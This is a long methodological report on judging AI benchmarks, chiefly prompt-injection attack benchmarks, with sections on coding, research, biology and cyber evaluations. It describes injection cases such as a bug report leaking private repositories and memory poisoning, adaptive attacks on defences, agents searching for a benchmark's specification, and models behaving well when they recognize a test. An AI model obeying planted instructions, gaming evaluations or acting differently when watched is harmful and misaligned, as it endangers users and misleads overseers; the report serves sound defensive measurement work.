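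As a further comparison, Chang and colleagues label six publicly documented attacks on deployed systems. In one, a public bug report led a coding agent to publish information from private repositories. In another, a document about Albert Einstein caused Microsoft's Copilot assistant to store a malicious rule that affected later conversations. Five of the six attacks have at least one of the rarer properties in the table above, such as hidden text or a change to the agent's memory.

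That does not mean five-sixths of real attacks are of this kind. Chang and colleagues chose the six for their variety, and all six are demonstrations, which show that an attack is possible but not how often criminals try it. Companies that operate agents can best supply a representative sample, because injection attempts pass through their systems. With such a sample, a benchmark developer could weight each kind of attack by how often it occurs and make a claim about ordinary attackers.

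### Errors in both directions

Unrealistically weak attacks make agents look safer than they are, while giving attackers unrealistically generous access makes agents look less safe than they are.

Agent Security Bench is the clearest example of a benchmark that gives attackers generous access. For each part of a task, the agent chooses which tools to have available. The benchmark then adds the attacker's tools to the selection, even if the agent did not choose them, and counts the attack as successful if the agent calls one. A real attacker who can only plant text in a web page could not add tools to the agent's selection. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely from all the tools, including the attacker's, the attack success rate fell from more than 70% to 9.25%.

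Research papers may also assume that attackers know more than they would in practice. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 9 of the 37 attack papers describe attacks that require access to a model's internals. Someone attacking a company's agent through email would not normally have that access if the model runs on its developer's servers. The attack might still work if it transfers from an open model, but researchers would need to test that separately.

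Scoring rules can also undercount or overcount successful attacks. Wang and colleagues argue that strict checks, such as looking for exact text, miss attacks that achieve their purpose in a slightly different form. Agent Security Bench's rule overcounts because it counts harmless tool calls as successful attacks.

A single benchmark can combine these errors. Even after the repair, Agent Security Bench uses fixed templates, which probably understate what a capable attacker could do, and its scoring rule probably overstates the harm. Nobody can tell from the 9.25% figure which error is larger, so calling it "conservative" would be unjustified.

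### From a success rate to a risk

Even a realistic attack success rate is only one part of a risk. For a year of use, a simple estimate is

expected loss = attempts × chance of reaching the agent × success rate × average harm.

The two agents in this example are invented.

| | Agent that sorts newsletters | Agent that pays invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious messages sent per year | 10,000 | 100 |
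| Share that reach the agent | 5% | 100% |
| Attack success rate | 10% | 1% |
| Successful attacks per year | 50 | 1 |
| Average harm | $200 | $500,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $10,000 | $500,000 |

The newsletter agent has ten times the attack success rate but one-fiftieth of the expected loss. A company that compared only success rates would improve the wrong agent first.

Benchmarks usually fix the chance of an attack reaching the agent at 100%, which is sensible for testing the agent because an attack that never arrives reveals nothing about it. But readers then have to account for that chance themselves. It can matter a lot, as in the LivePI results for Claude Opus 4.6, where 15 of the 18 failures were in group chats, 2 involved code repositories and 1 came by email. For a company whose agent reads only emails, files and web posts, in equal numbers, the relevant failure rate is 1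 in 150, or less than 1%. For a company that uses the agent only in group chats with strangers, it is 100%. The overall rate of 10.7% would mislead both companies because it depends on how many attacks the developers wrote for each channel.

The factors in the formula also affect one another. Criminals who find an attack that works may send it to every user of the same agent, so the number of attempts rises with the success rate. They will also put more effort into attacking an agent that controls a bank account than one that sorts newsletters. A success rate measured with low-effort attacks may therefore be too low for the agent that can do the most harm.

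Repeated attempts matter as well. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A benchmark that reports one attempt per scenario therefore measures something different from one that lets the attacker keep trying, and a good report states how many attempts the attacker gets.

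### Does only the worst case matter?

Some security engineers would object that realism doesn't matter. Attackers look for the weakest spot, and one success may be enough to empty an account. An average success rate of 2% over typical attacks is therefore little reassurance, because an attacker who finds out which 2% work can send only those.

A single successful attack within the threat model refutes the claim that no attacker can succeed, however unusual the attack is. Researchers looking for such counterexamples don't need a representative sample of attacks, and strange attacks may be the most informative.

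However, a fixed benchmark does not establish the worst case either. The success rate of the best possible attack is at least as high as that of the best attack in the benchmark, which is at least as high as the benchmark's average:

average of tested attacks ≤ best tested attack ≤ best possible attack.

A benchmark can therefore show that the worst case is bad, but a low attack success rate doesn't rule that out. The Sanitizer stopped all of AgentDojo's attacks, which cover 949 combinations of a user task and an attacker goal. Even if these were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The combinations are also much less varied than a random sample would be. For instance, the office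 suite's 560 combinations come from only 40 user tasks and 14 attacker goals.

Reporting the upper limit on the success rate along with the zero is still good practice. Shayoni and colleagues report a limit of 1.58% for 0 successes in 240 attacks. Those attacks are 80 scenarios, each run on three models, so a cautious reader might treat them as 80 separate cases, which raises the limit to about 4.6%. Neither limit applies to kinds of attack that the benchmark leaves out.

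The worst case also depends on what the threat model allows an attacker to do. If the attacker may do anything, including log in with a stolen password, every system fails and the comparison is useless. Deciding which attackers to include therefore requires judging which ones the system will realistically face.

A system's design can sometimes justify a claim about every attack within a stated threat model. CaMeL works out the agent's sequence of actions from the user's request alone, so text from an email or web page cannot add a step. This protects against a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has thought of, a guarantee that testing cannot provide. But the protection covers only what the design controls. Chang and colleagues' variants change the content of an action but not the sequence, and one succeeded against CaMeL.

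Protection of this kind can also make an agent less useful. In the same test, the agent completed only 27.5% of users' tasks with CaMeL, compared with 90% with PromptArmor. A company that finds this loss too great has to accept a defence that some attacks will get past, so it needs to know how likely those attacks are.

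## Judging whether benchmark tasks measure real capabilities

Like an attack success rate, the share of users' tasks that an agent completes, such as the 27.5% with CaMeL, is of little use to a company unless the benchmark's tasks resemble the work its staff will give the agent. To find the differences, the company can ask what the designers left out so that a program could grade the tasks, who does this work in practice and what context they have, and what result outside the benchmark the score should predict.

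### What SWE-bench Verified leaves out

Designers rarely publish a list of what they left out, but readers can often infer it from the rules for admitting tasks. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) summarizes the rules for SWE-bench Verified. The designers collected pull requests (proposed code changes) from open-source Python projects and kept only merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed at least one test file. Engineers then removed issues with vague descriptions or overly strict tests.

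Each rule makes grading easier but excludes some of the work developers do. Every task requires a code change, so an agent never has to conclude that a report is mistaken. The agent also rarely has to ask a user what a vague report means. Work that developers don't usually check with automated tests, such as writing documentation, is mostly missing.

Epoch AI considers the set-up realistic and says that a model receives what a maintainer would see: the code before the fix and the issue description. But a maintainer also remembers why the project works as it does and can ask colleagues. The benchmark is probably more like an outsider's first contribution than a maintainer's usual work.

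A patch (a set of changed lines) is normally useful to a project only if its maintainers accept it, so acceptance is the outcome a coding benchmark should predict. Researchers can ask maintainers whether they would accept a given patch.

### Would maintainers merge the patches?

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers from three of SWE-bench's twelve projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. They decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, and accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%.

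After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, compared with 35 points without it. Together, these gaps imply an average benchmark score of about 58%, a raw merge rate of 23% and an adjusted merge rate of 33%.

Dividing by 0.68 applies the earlier correction for grader errors, assuming that maintainers reject 32% of good patches and never accept bad ones. If they sometimes accept bad patches, the true share of good ones is lower than 33%. The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%. METR's error bars leave out this uncertainty. Across that interval, the gap would range from 16 to 30 points, so strict reviewing alone is unlikely to explain it.

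The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the issue or broke other code, which makes them false passes. They rejected others for verbose code or for not following the project's conventions, even though the patches worked. If the task is to fix a bug, the grader was right to pass the working patches, and the benchmark measures something narrower than a useful contribution. GPT-5 did considerably worse on code quality than Anthropic's models, so ranking models by merge rate could give a different order from ranking them by test results.

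METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a developer would usually revise the patch after a review, and METR expects better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current models. METR found weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than benchmark scores, but this evidence largely disappeared when it included only models that were the best available at their release.

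The gap between passing tests and being ready to merge may be wider for larger changes. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), which used 18 tasks from two large projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed some of the model's patches by hand and found none ready to merge. The human versions of those changes averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. However, METR's own staff did the earlier reviews and may have been stricter than the maintainers.

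A maintainer's approval is an imperfect criterion too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 fixes that coding agents wrote to make software faster and maintainers merged. When the researchers timed them, 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 had no significant effect or made the software slower.

Some newer benchmarks are designed to grade more of what maintainers care about. For FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, maintainers wrote rubrics for deciding whether they would merge a patch (AI Beat, 2026). *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) draws its tasks from real coding sessions and uses a language model to score clarity, design and fit with the project separately from whether the code works. These graders cover more of the construct than unit tests do, but they depend more on judgement, so developers need to check them against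 human reviews.

### Banking software and 944 benchmark tasks

Benchmark tasks may also differ from a company's work. *Beyond Surface Metrics* (Eun, 2026) compares 944 tasks from three coding benchmarks, mostly SWE-bench Pro, with 2,925 issues from Apache Fineract, an open-source banking platform. It labels each task and issue with the conditions a finished change must satisfy, using twelve kinds of condition, such as correct calculations, correct timing and the preservation of existing data.

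SWE-bench Pro tasks had more conditions on average than Fineract issues (2.5 versus 1.8), and the two also differed in which conditions occurred together. Among Fineract issues with a condition about timing, 49% also had one about calculation, compared with 6% (5 of 86) of benchmark tasks with a timing condition. In one Fineract request, a bank wants to change a loan's interest rate from a date in the past. The software must both recalculate the repayments from that date and keep the number of instalments the same.

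Much of this contrast probably comes from banking, where amounts depend on dates, and a comparison with another company's software might not find it. Eun also labelled the benchmark tasks without a second person checking them, and did not measure whether agents find the Fineract issues harder. A bank could still take the result as a reason to write some of its own test tasks that combine timing with calculation.

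Matching tasks by size is a poor substitute for this kind of comparison. Eun paired benchmark tasks that had the same type of issue, the same number of changed files, and a similar number of changed lines. In 57% of the 1,177 pairs, the two tasks shared no conditions.

He also inspected the tests for four tasks. One task, from the forum program NodeBB, required an upgrade to convert existing users' chat settings to a new format. The tests he read create users who already have the new settings and never run the conversion, so a patch that omitted it might pass and then fail on a live forum. By contrast, the tests for Navidrome, a music server, make a real backup of a database, destroy the original and restore it from the backup. Automatic grading can therefore cover such requirements if someone writes tests for them.

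### From writing code to shipping software

A company may care less about individual patches than about how much software it ships. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, increased commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

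Their explanation is that people still have to review code and manage releases, and more code is of limited use without more of that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one can do little to replace the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, output *Y* depends on the amount of code *X* and human effort *H*:

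*Y* = (½*X*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>.

If *X* and *H* both start at 1, raising *X* to 2.8 (an increase of 180%) raises *Y* by only 24%. An unlimited supply of code would raise *Y* by 26%. A benchmark could therefore measure coding ability perfectly and still be a poor guide to how much software reaches users, because other factors are the main limit.

In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. The extra apps may be worse, or users may need longer to find them. The study is observational, measures quality only indirectly and leaves out software that companies build for internal use.

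More favourable evidence comes from Epoch AI's analysis of 7,524 merged pull requests in the public repository for OpenAI's Codex. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. But AI models estimated those times, and developers of a coding agent are probably unusually good at using one.

A randomized trial would be stronger evidence, but such trials are becoming harder to run. METR's 2025 trial found that AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that METR could not get reliable results from a follow-up, partly because developers were unwilling to work without AI.

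### What research benchmarks decide in advance

Benchmarks of AI research have a similar problem, because their designers have usually done the hardest part of the work to grade. The descriptions of MLE-bench and CORE-Bench below are based on *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

| Benchmark | What the agent does | How its work is graded | What others have already decided |
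|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Enters 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle | The competition's own measure, compared with human entrants | The question, the data and the measure of success |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduces published studies from their code and data | A program checks the reproduced results | The question, the method and most of the code |
| PaperBench | Rebuilds published machine-learning research without the original code | A rubric that divides the work into small steps | The question, the method and what counts as a result |

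A high score on any of these three is evidence of research engineering skill, but none of them requires an agent to choose a question worth answering or decide when an idea has failed.

Kirgis and colleagues tested more of those skills with "shadow evaluations". They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave it to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power and access to the web. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Because their findings were not public, the agent could not look them up, and its training data could not have included them.

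The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small, handmade or synthetic datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and used less than half of the model budget. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later raised, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of designing better experiments.

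Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's scaffold and got similar results. This makes it less likely that a fault in the first scaffold explains the results, but the evidence still covers only two research questions.

Two cases are enough to refute the claim that these agents could reliably produce publishable research, but too few to give a useful estimate of how often agents succeed. An agent that could write an acceptable paper 77% of the time would still fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. The cases are more informative about what went wrong, since the records contain six days of decisions and other researchers can look for the same faults in larger samples.

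The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Ordinary blind review has different weaknesses. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances. A better test might mix the agents' papers with human ones on the same question, much as METR did with patches. Kirgis and colleagues plan to try newer models on more papers.

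Readers often cannot check claims about AI research agents themselves. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found that 83% of 24 systems released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result.

### Biology tests and a laboratory trial

The threat from dangerous capabilities is often a person using an AI assistant, but most benchmarks test the assistant alone. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that leading models had outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. They chose the models for their trial partly based on results from such benchmarks, and used versions without safety classifiers.

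The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the models. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus.

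| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. A later analysis pooled all five tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with access to the models also got further through the procedures, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

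In this trial, models that beat experts on a benchmark did not greatly increase what novices could finish. A novice using a model can fail by asking the wrong question, not recognizing a wrong answer or making a mistake when carrying out a correct one by hand. The models gave useful instructions for growing cells but often produced incorrect DNA sequences for the assembly task. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

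This result counts against using benchmark scores alone to predict how much a model will help a novice. It is not evidence that the benchmarks fail to measure knowledge, or that models cannot help a trained biologist. It also does not establish that today's models would help as little. The trial took place between June and August 2025, and since then developers have released many stronger models and people have become more used to working with them.

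### Puzzles, simulated networks and real systems

Cyber benchmarks differ in how much of an attack they include. Cybench consists of 40 "capture the flag" challenges, security puzzles in which a solver must break into a program and retrieve hidden text. The answers are easy to check, and the puzzles are good evidence of technical skill. But the designers have already chosen each target and made sure it has a weakness, so the puzzles don't test whether a solver can find a vulnerable target.

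The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network requires an agent to carry out a 32-step attack. If the agent completes each step with probability *q*, independently and without retries, it completes the whole attack with probability *q*³², which is 19% when *q* is 95% and 52% when *q* is 98%. A three-point improvement that would barely show up on a set of puzzles can therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that succeeds about half the time. Real agents can often retry a failed step, which makes long attacks easier than this calculation suggests.

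Real systems have defenders who may notice an intruder. If they have a 5% chance of catching an agent at each of 32 steps, they will stop 81% of attacks before they finish. Success in a simulation without active defenders is therefore better evidence of how an agent would perform against poorly monitored networks than against well-defended ones.

Evaluators can test agents on real systems through bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report weaknesses. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) suggests adapting these programmes, but notes that live tests could damage working systems and are hard to repeat. Simulated networks remain useful because every agent can be tested on the same one.

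### How security tasks age

Security benchmarks also go out of date quickly. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that researchers used intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s for more than a decade, although these were obsolete within two years. They expect the same of Cybench and of CyberGym, which uses known security flaws. Developers fix the flaws, other people publish explanations, and new models learn from those explanations. Scores may then rise without any improvement in skill, while the test lacks newer kinds of flaws.

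Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, which updates its basket of goods as people's purchases change. They suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and adding a set based on recent flaws.

New tasks in a benchmark may be easier or harder than the old ones, so developers should run some of the same models on both versions. Costa (2026) did this in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* for METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. Across seven models, a doubling on the old version corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one. Joining the two sets of results into one trend without adjustment would have made progress look faster after the change. Costa estimates that detecting a difference half as large would take about 31 models.

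### Training on public tasks

Any public benchmark is at risk of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include the benchmark's tasks or answers. Testing the benchmark's code cannot detect contamination, because the grader should accept a correct solution even if the model memorized it.

Suppose a model has memorized a share *m* of the tasks and passes all of those, and can solve a share *p* of the rest. Its score will be

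*s* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*p*.

If a model scores 60% on a benchmark but has memorized the answers to 30% of the tasks, it would solve only about 43% of the tasks without memorization, assuming the memorized tasks are no easier than the others. People outside the company that trained the model usually can't measure how many tasks it has memorized, so evaluators look for indirect evidence.

New tasks are the most useful check for contamination, but a model might score lower on them only because they are harder. A model trained before either set existed can help to separate the two explanations. Suppose this older model scores 50% on the old tasks and 45% on the new ones, while a recent model scores 70% and 50%. If the new tasks are about five points harder for both models, the other 15 points of the recent model's drop suggest contamination.

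Developers can also put a canary, a unique random string, in the benchmark's files. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on those files. Failure to reproduce it is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the answers, since the model may have learned them from a discussion on another website.

Keeping the tasks private helps but may not be enough. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that training on security puzzles in the usual format improves a model's scores even if it has never seen the puzzles in the test. If so, a developer would need tasks in an unfamiliar format to measure how much of the skill carries over.

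### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently when its input contains signs of a test. BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts online. After processing about 30 million tokens (pieces of text), some agents inferred that they were being evaluated and searched the web for the benchmark's specification. Any points they gained that way would overstate their research ability.

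Errors in safety benchmarks are more likely to understate a model's risk. If a model takes a harmful action in 10% of ordinary sessions but recognizes 90% of test sessions and always behaves well in those, the benchmark will record a rate of about 1%. This will happen even if the grader judges every session correctly, and rerunning the benchmark will give about the same result. A model might also underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities, which would make it look less dangerous than it is.

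To check whether signs of a test affect a model's behaviour, evaluators can write two versions of each scenario that differ only in those signs, such as an obviously invented company name. If the model behaves differently, that is evidence that the signs matter. If it doesn't, it may have missed the signs or recognized both versions as tests. Evaluators can also read the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognize a test without writing that down. Records of real use avoid the problem, although rare failures may take a long time to appear in them.

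### What artificial tasks are good for

Realistic evaluations are slow and expensive. Hong and colleagues needed 153 people for eight weeks, and developers had released newer models before the results appeared. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each paper's authors had to spend days on a review. Researchers can run a set of narrow, artificial tasks on the day a model comes out, with enough attempts to detect small differences.

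Artificial tasks also let a researcher vary one factor at a time. To learn why an agent fails to repair the invoice program from earlier sections, a researcher could write fifty versions that contain the same bug but differ in length. If the success rate falls steadily as the program gets longer, the difficulty is probably in finding the bug. Real repair jobs rarely allow such a clean comparison because they differ in many ways at once.

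However, the results support narrower claims. An agent that repairs all fifty programs has shown that it can repair that bug in programs of those lengths, but not that it would have noticed the bug from a customer's complaint or recognized that the customer had misread the invoice. A failure can be more informative, because an agent that cannot find a bug in a short program is unlikely to find one in a large program. Narrow tests are therefore often better for ruling out a broad ability than for establishing one, as long as the failure reflects the agent's ability and not the test conditions.

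### Scores that are too low

A low score sometimes reflects the test conditions, since a weak scaffold or a tight time limit can hide ability. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looks for another such condition, SWE-bench tests that reject reasonable fixes. Costa notes that scores at a fixed budget can understate what systems can do, and can even change how they rank, because some systems gain more than others from extra attempts or computing time.

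A score that is too low may lead a company to pass over a useful coding assistant. The same error could be much worse for a government assessing the risk of cyberattacks, because an attacker can improve the scaffold and spend more than the evaluators did. An evaluator who wants to claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability should therefore try several scaffolds and increase the budget until the results stop improving. If the results are still improving when the budget is exhausted, the evaluator can claim only that the model failed within that budget.

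## A worked assessment of an attack benchmark

Each check allows a benchmark's developers to publish a little more. The example below and all its numbers are invented, but the cited studies are real.

The benchmark tests an AI agent that handles a user's email, with a filter that deletes suspicious instructions. Each of its 200 scenarios has an inbox, a routine request from the user and one email with a planted instruction, such as one to forward a contract to an outside address. The agent runs once per scenario. The grader records 24 successful attacks (12%), and the developers plan to announce that "the agent resists 88% of prompt-injection attacks".

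So far, they may publish only this: "Our grader recorded a successful attack in 24 of 200 runs."

### Did the planted instructions arrive?

The developers search the text that the model received in each run for the planted instruction. It is missing from 40 runs because a software fault put the email in a folder that the agent's mail tool cannot open. None of the 24 recorded successes came from these runs, so excluding them raises the success rate to 24 of 160, or 15%.

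To check whether the email reached the model, it is better to search the model's input than to trust a log entry recording that the software planted it. In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) describe a toolkit that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into prompt-injection tests. When they connected it to the CaMeL defence, the software could record an attack as delivered while the agent used a different copy of the data.

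Whether to drop the 40 runs depends on why the instruction was missing. Here the software failed, so the runs did not test the attack. If the agent had finished its task without opening the email, a company might reasonably count that as a failed attack. This often happens when the attack comes late in a task. In the 20 scenarios of *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), each extra step before the planted text cut the odds of success to about a third, mainly because more agents finished before reaching it.

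Wang and colleagues publish two attack success rates for MetaPI, one that counts every attack and one that leaves out attacks that never reached the agent. The two can differ widely. With Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, 1 of 48 attacks on personal-assistant tasks succeeded (2%), but 44 never reached the model, so the second rate is 1 in 4 (25%). On command-line tasks, attacks on CaMeL had a 0% success rate because none reached the agent.

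In the 160 runs where the planted instruction reached the agent, the email benchmark's grader recorded 24 successes (15%). Nobody has checked the grader, so the developers can now report that count but can't claim that 15% of the attacks that reached the agent succeeded.

### Were the successes really attacks?

Two people independently read the records of all 160 runs and agreed that 8 of the 24 successes were legitimate actions. In five, the user had asked the agent to send a report to an outside accountant, and the grader counts any email to an outside address as a success. In the other three, the planted text in a supplier's email changed the price on the supplier's own invoice, and the agent paid the new price.

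Whether the three invoices count as attacks is debatable. In MetaPI, Wang and colleagues propose that text from someone with a legitimate part in the task counts as an attack only if it tries to control something that person has no right to decide. A supplier may set its own price, and a job applicant may describe their own qualifications, but the applicant may not tell the agent to hire them. A company worried about overcharging might still want to count the invoices, which would make the rate 19 of 160, or about 12%. The developers therefore have to publish their rule along with the rate.

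An easier check is to run each scenario without the planted text. This would expose the mistake in the five accountant cases, where the grader would still record a success, but not in the three invoice cases, where the agent did act on the planted text. Even a sound grader may record a few successes in such runs. In *LongPIBench* (2026), one model met the attacker's goal in 2% of email summaries that contained no attack.

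Reading only the recorded successes could lower the rate but never raise it, so the two readers also read the 136 recorded failures and found no missed attacks. A random sample of 50 failures with no missed attacks would have been less reassuring, because the other 86 could still plausibly have included as many as six. For a larger benchmark, a sample may be the only practical option. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), three experts each labelled 300 run records, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts with a language-model grader's.

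The developers can then fix the grader to check who received each email and what it contained. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) scores attacks this way, separately from the user's task, because an agent can complete the task and still carry out the attack.

The corrected count is 16 of 160, or 10%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 6% to 16%. Wilson's method works better than the simple formula for rates near zero. The interval applies to other scenarios written in the same way, and it would probably be too narrow if many of the 160 scenarios shared the same planted instruction.

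The corrected rate of 10% is close to the original 12% only because the missing emails lowered the original rate while the legitimate actions raised it. Of the 200 original verdicts, 48 were wrong or meaningless.

A low rate could also mean that the agent does very little. Shaw found that one small model could not call tools, and described its security as unmeasurable. The email agent completes 130 of the 160 user requests without an attack, so its low rate is not due to inactivity.

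The developers can now report that the agent did what the attacker wanted in 16 of the 160 runs where the planted instruction reached it (10%, 95% interval 6 to 16%). They cannot report 10% as the attack success rate for all 200 scenarios, because the instruction did not reach the agent in the other 40. If it had, anywhere from none to all of those attacks could have worked, so the rate for all 200 could be between 8% and 28%.

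### Does a second team get the same result?

A second team ports the 160 scenarios to another evaluation framework and records 15 successes, or about 9%. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has done similar work on a real benchmark with *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a version of AgentDojo that runs in the Inspect framework.

The results for individual scenarios matter more than the totals of 16 and 15, which are almost identical. Suppose 13 attacks succeeded for both teams, 3 only for the first and 2 only for the second. The 95% interval for the difference between the two success rates is then roughly −2 to +3 percentage points. If no attack had succeeded for both teams, the same totals would give an interval of about −6 to +7 points, and the developers would also have to explain why the two frameworks disagreed about every successful attack.

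The developers should not pool the results into 31 successes in 320 runs, because there are still only 160 scenarios.

The developers can now publish the statement that "a second team ran the same 160 scenarios in another framework and recorded 15 successes". That result doesn't justify the claim that "independent research confirms that about 10% of prompt-injection attacks succeed", because both teams used the same emails and the same definition of success, and a fault in either would affect both results.

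### What if the attackers know the defence?

The developers next invite a team of attackers and tell them how the filter works. The attackers practise on the 40 scenarios left out earlier, which the developers have repaired, and then write one new email for each of the 160 scenarios. This time 60 attacks succeed (37.5%, with an interval of about 30 to 45%).

The earlier corrections changed how people counted the original runs, but this result comes from different emails, so it does not correct the 10%. Both rates can be accurate, because the 10% is how often a fixed set of instructions works and the 37.5% is how often this team succeeds after this much preparation. Their average, about 24%, would not measure either of these.

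A real test produced an even larger increase. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes attacks on an agent built on a Claude model from October 2024. The strongest of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 11% of the time. NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office suite. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the remaining tasks.

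Separating practice tasks from test tasks matters because attacks tuned on the test tasks might exploit details specific to those tasks. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three suites, so attackers may not need to know much about the system they are attacking.

Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. For five attacker goals, NIST found that the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every goal had a 57% chance on each independent attempt, all of them would almost certainly have succeeded within 25 tries. The goals must therefore differ, with some remaining hard to achieve even after repeated attempts. For the same reason, nobody can calculate from the email benchmark's 37.5% what would happen if each attacker had 25 tries, so the developers would have to run that test.

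NIST's five goals also differed in how much harm they would do. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and demand a ransom. An average gives these equal weight, so the developers should publish the number of successes for each goal.

They can now report that attackers who knew the defence and had practised on 40 other scenarios succeeded in 60 of 160 scenarios, with one attempt at each (37.5%, 95% interval 30 to 45%). This result doesn't support the broader claim that "even attackers who know the defence usually fail", because other attackers might have more skill, time or attempts.

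### Do the scenarios resemble real mail?

All of these counts would be the same whether the developers had copied the inboxes from a real company or made them up, so answering this question requires evidence from outside the benchmark. One source would be a sample of the mail a deployed agent receives and the requests its users make.

Such a sample can change the expected rate even if the agent stays the same. Suppose that half of the 160 user requests are for summaries and half ask the agent to act on an email. The original attacks succeeded in 2 of the 80 summary requests (2.5%) and 14 of the 80 others (17.5%). For a company whose users ask for summaries nine times out of ten, the expected rate with these attacks is

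0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 17.5% = 4%.

For a company with the opposite mix, it is 16%. This adjustment works only for differences that the benchmark includes. If every inbox in the benchmark has 20 emails, the results cannot show what would happen in an inbox with 20,000, where the agent might never open the malicious one.

Attacks may also arrive by routes other than email. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same malicious text either in a tool's output or in the description that tells the agent what the tool does. Moving the text reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models. GPT-4.1's attack success rate fell from 55% to 7%, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 9% to 75%. For most models, the rate measured on tool outputs was at or near the higher of the two rates. But the email benchmark's developers cannot know whether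 this is true of a particular model until they test it both ways.

They could make the attacks more varied by borrowing entries from the public contest described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), though these entries are not a sample of criminals' emails either.

The developers can report that they wrote the scenarios themselves and have not compared them with the mail that deployed agents receive. Without that comparison, they should not claim that about one in ten malicious emails will succeed against this agent.

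### A table for reviewers

Reviewers have few agreed standards to apply to a paper like this. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* stated that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations were only beginning to emerge. The table lists what a reviewer could ask for in the meantime. The row on usefulness follows Bhagwatkar and colleagues' recommendation that every prompt-injection benchmark measure how many user tasks the agent completes, both with and without attacks.

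| Check | Evidence to ask for | Claim it supports | Claim it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
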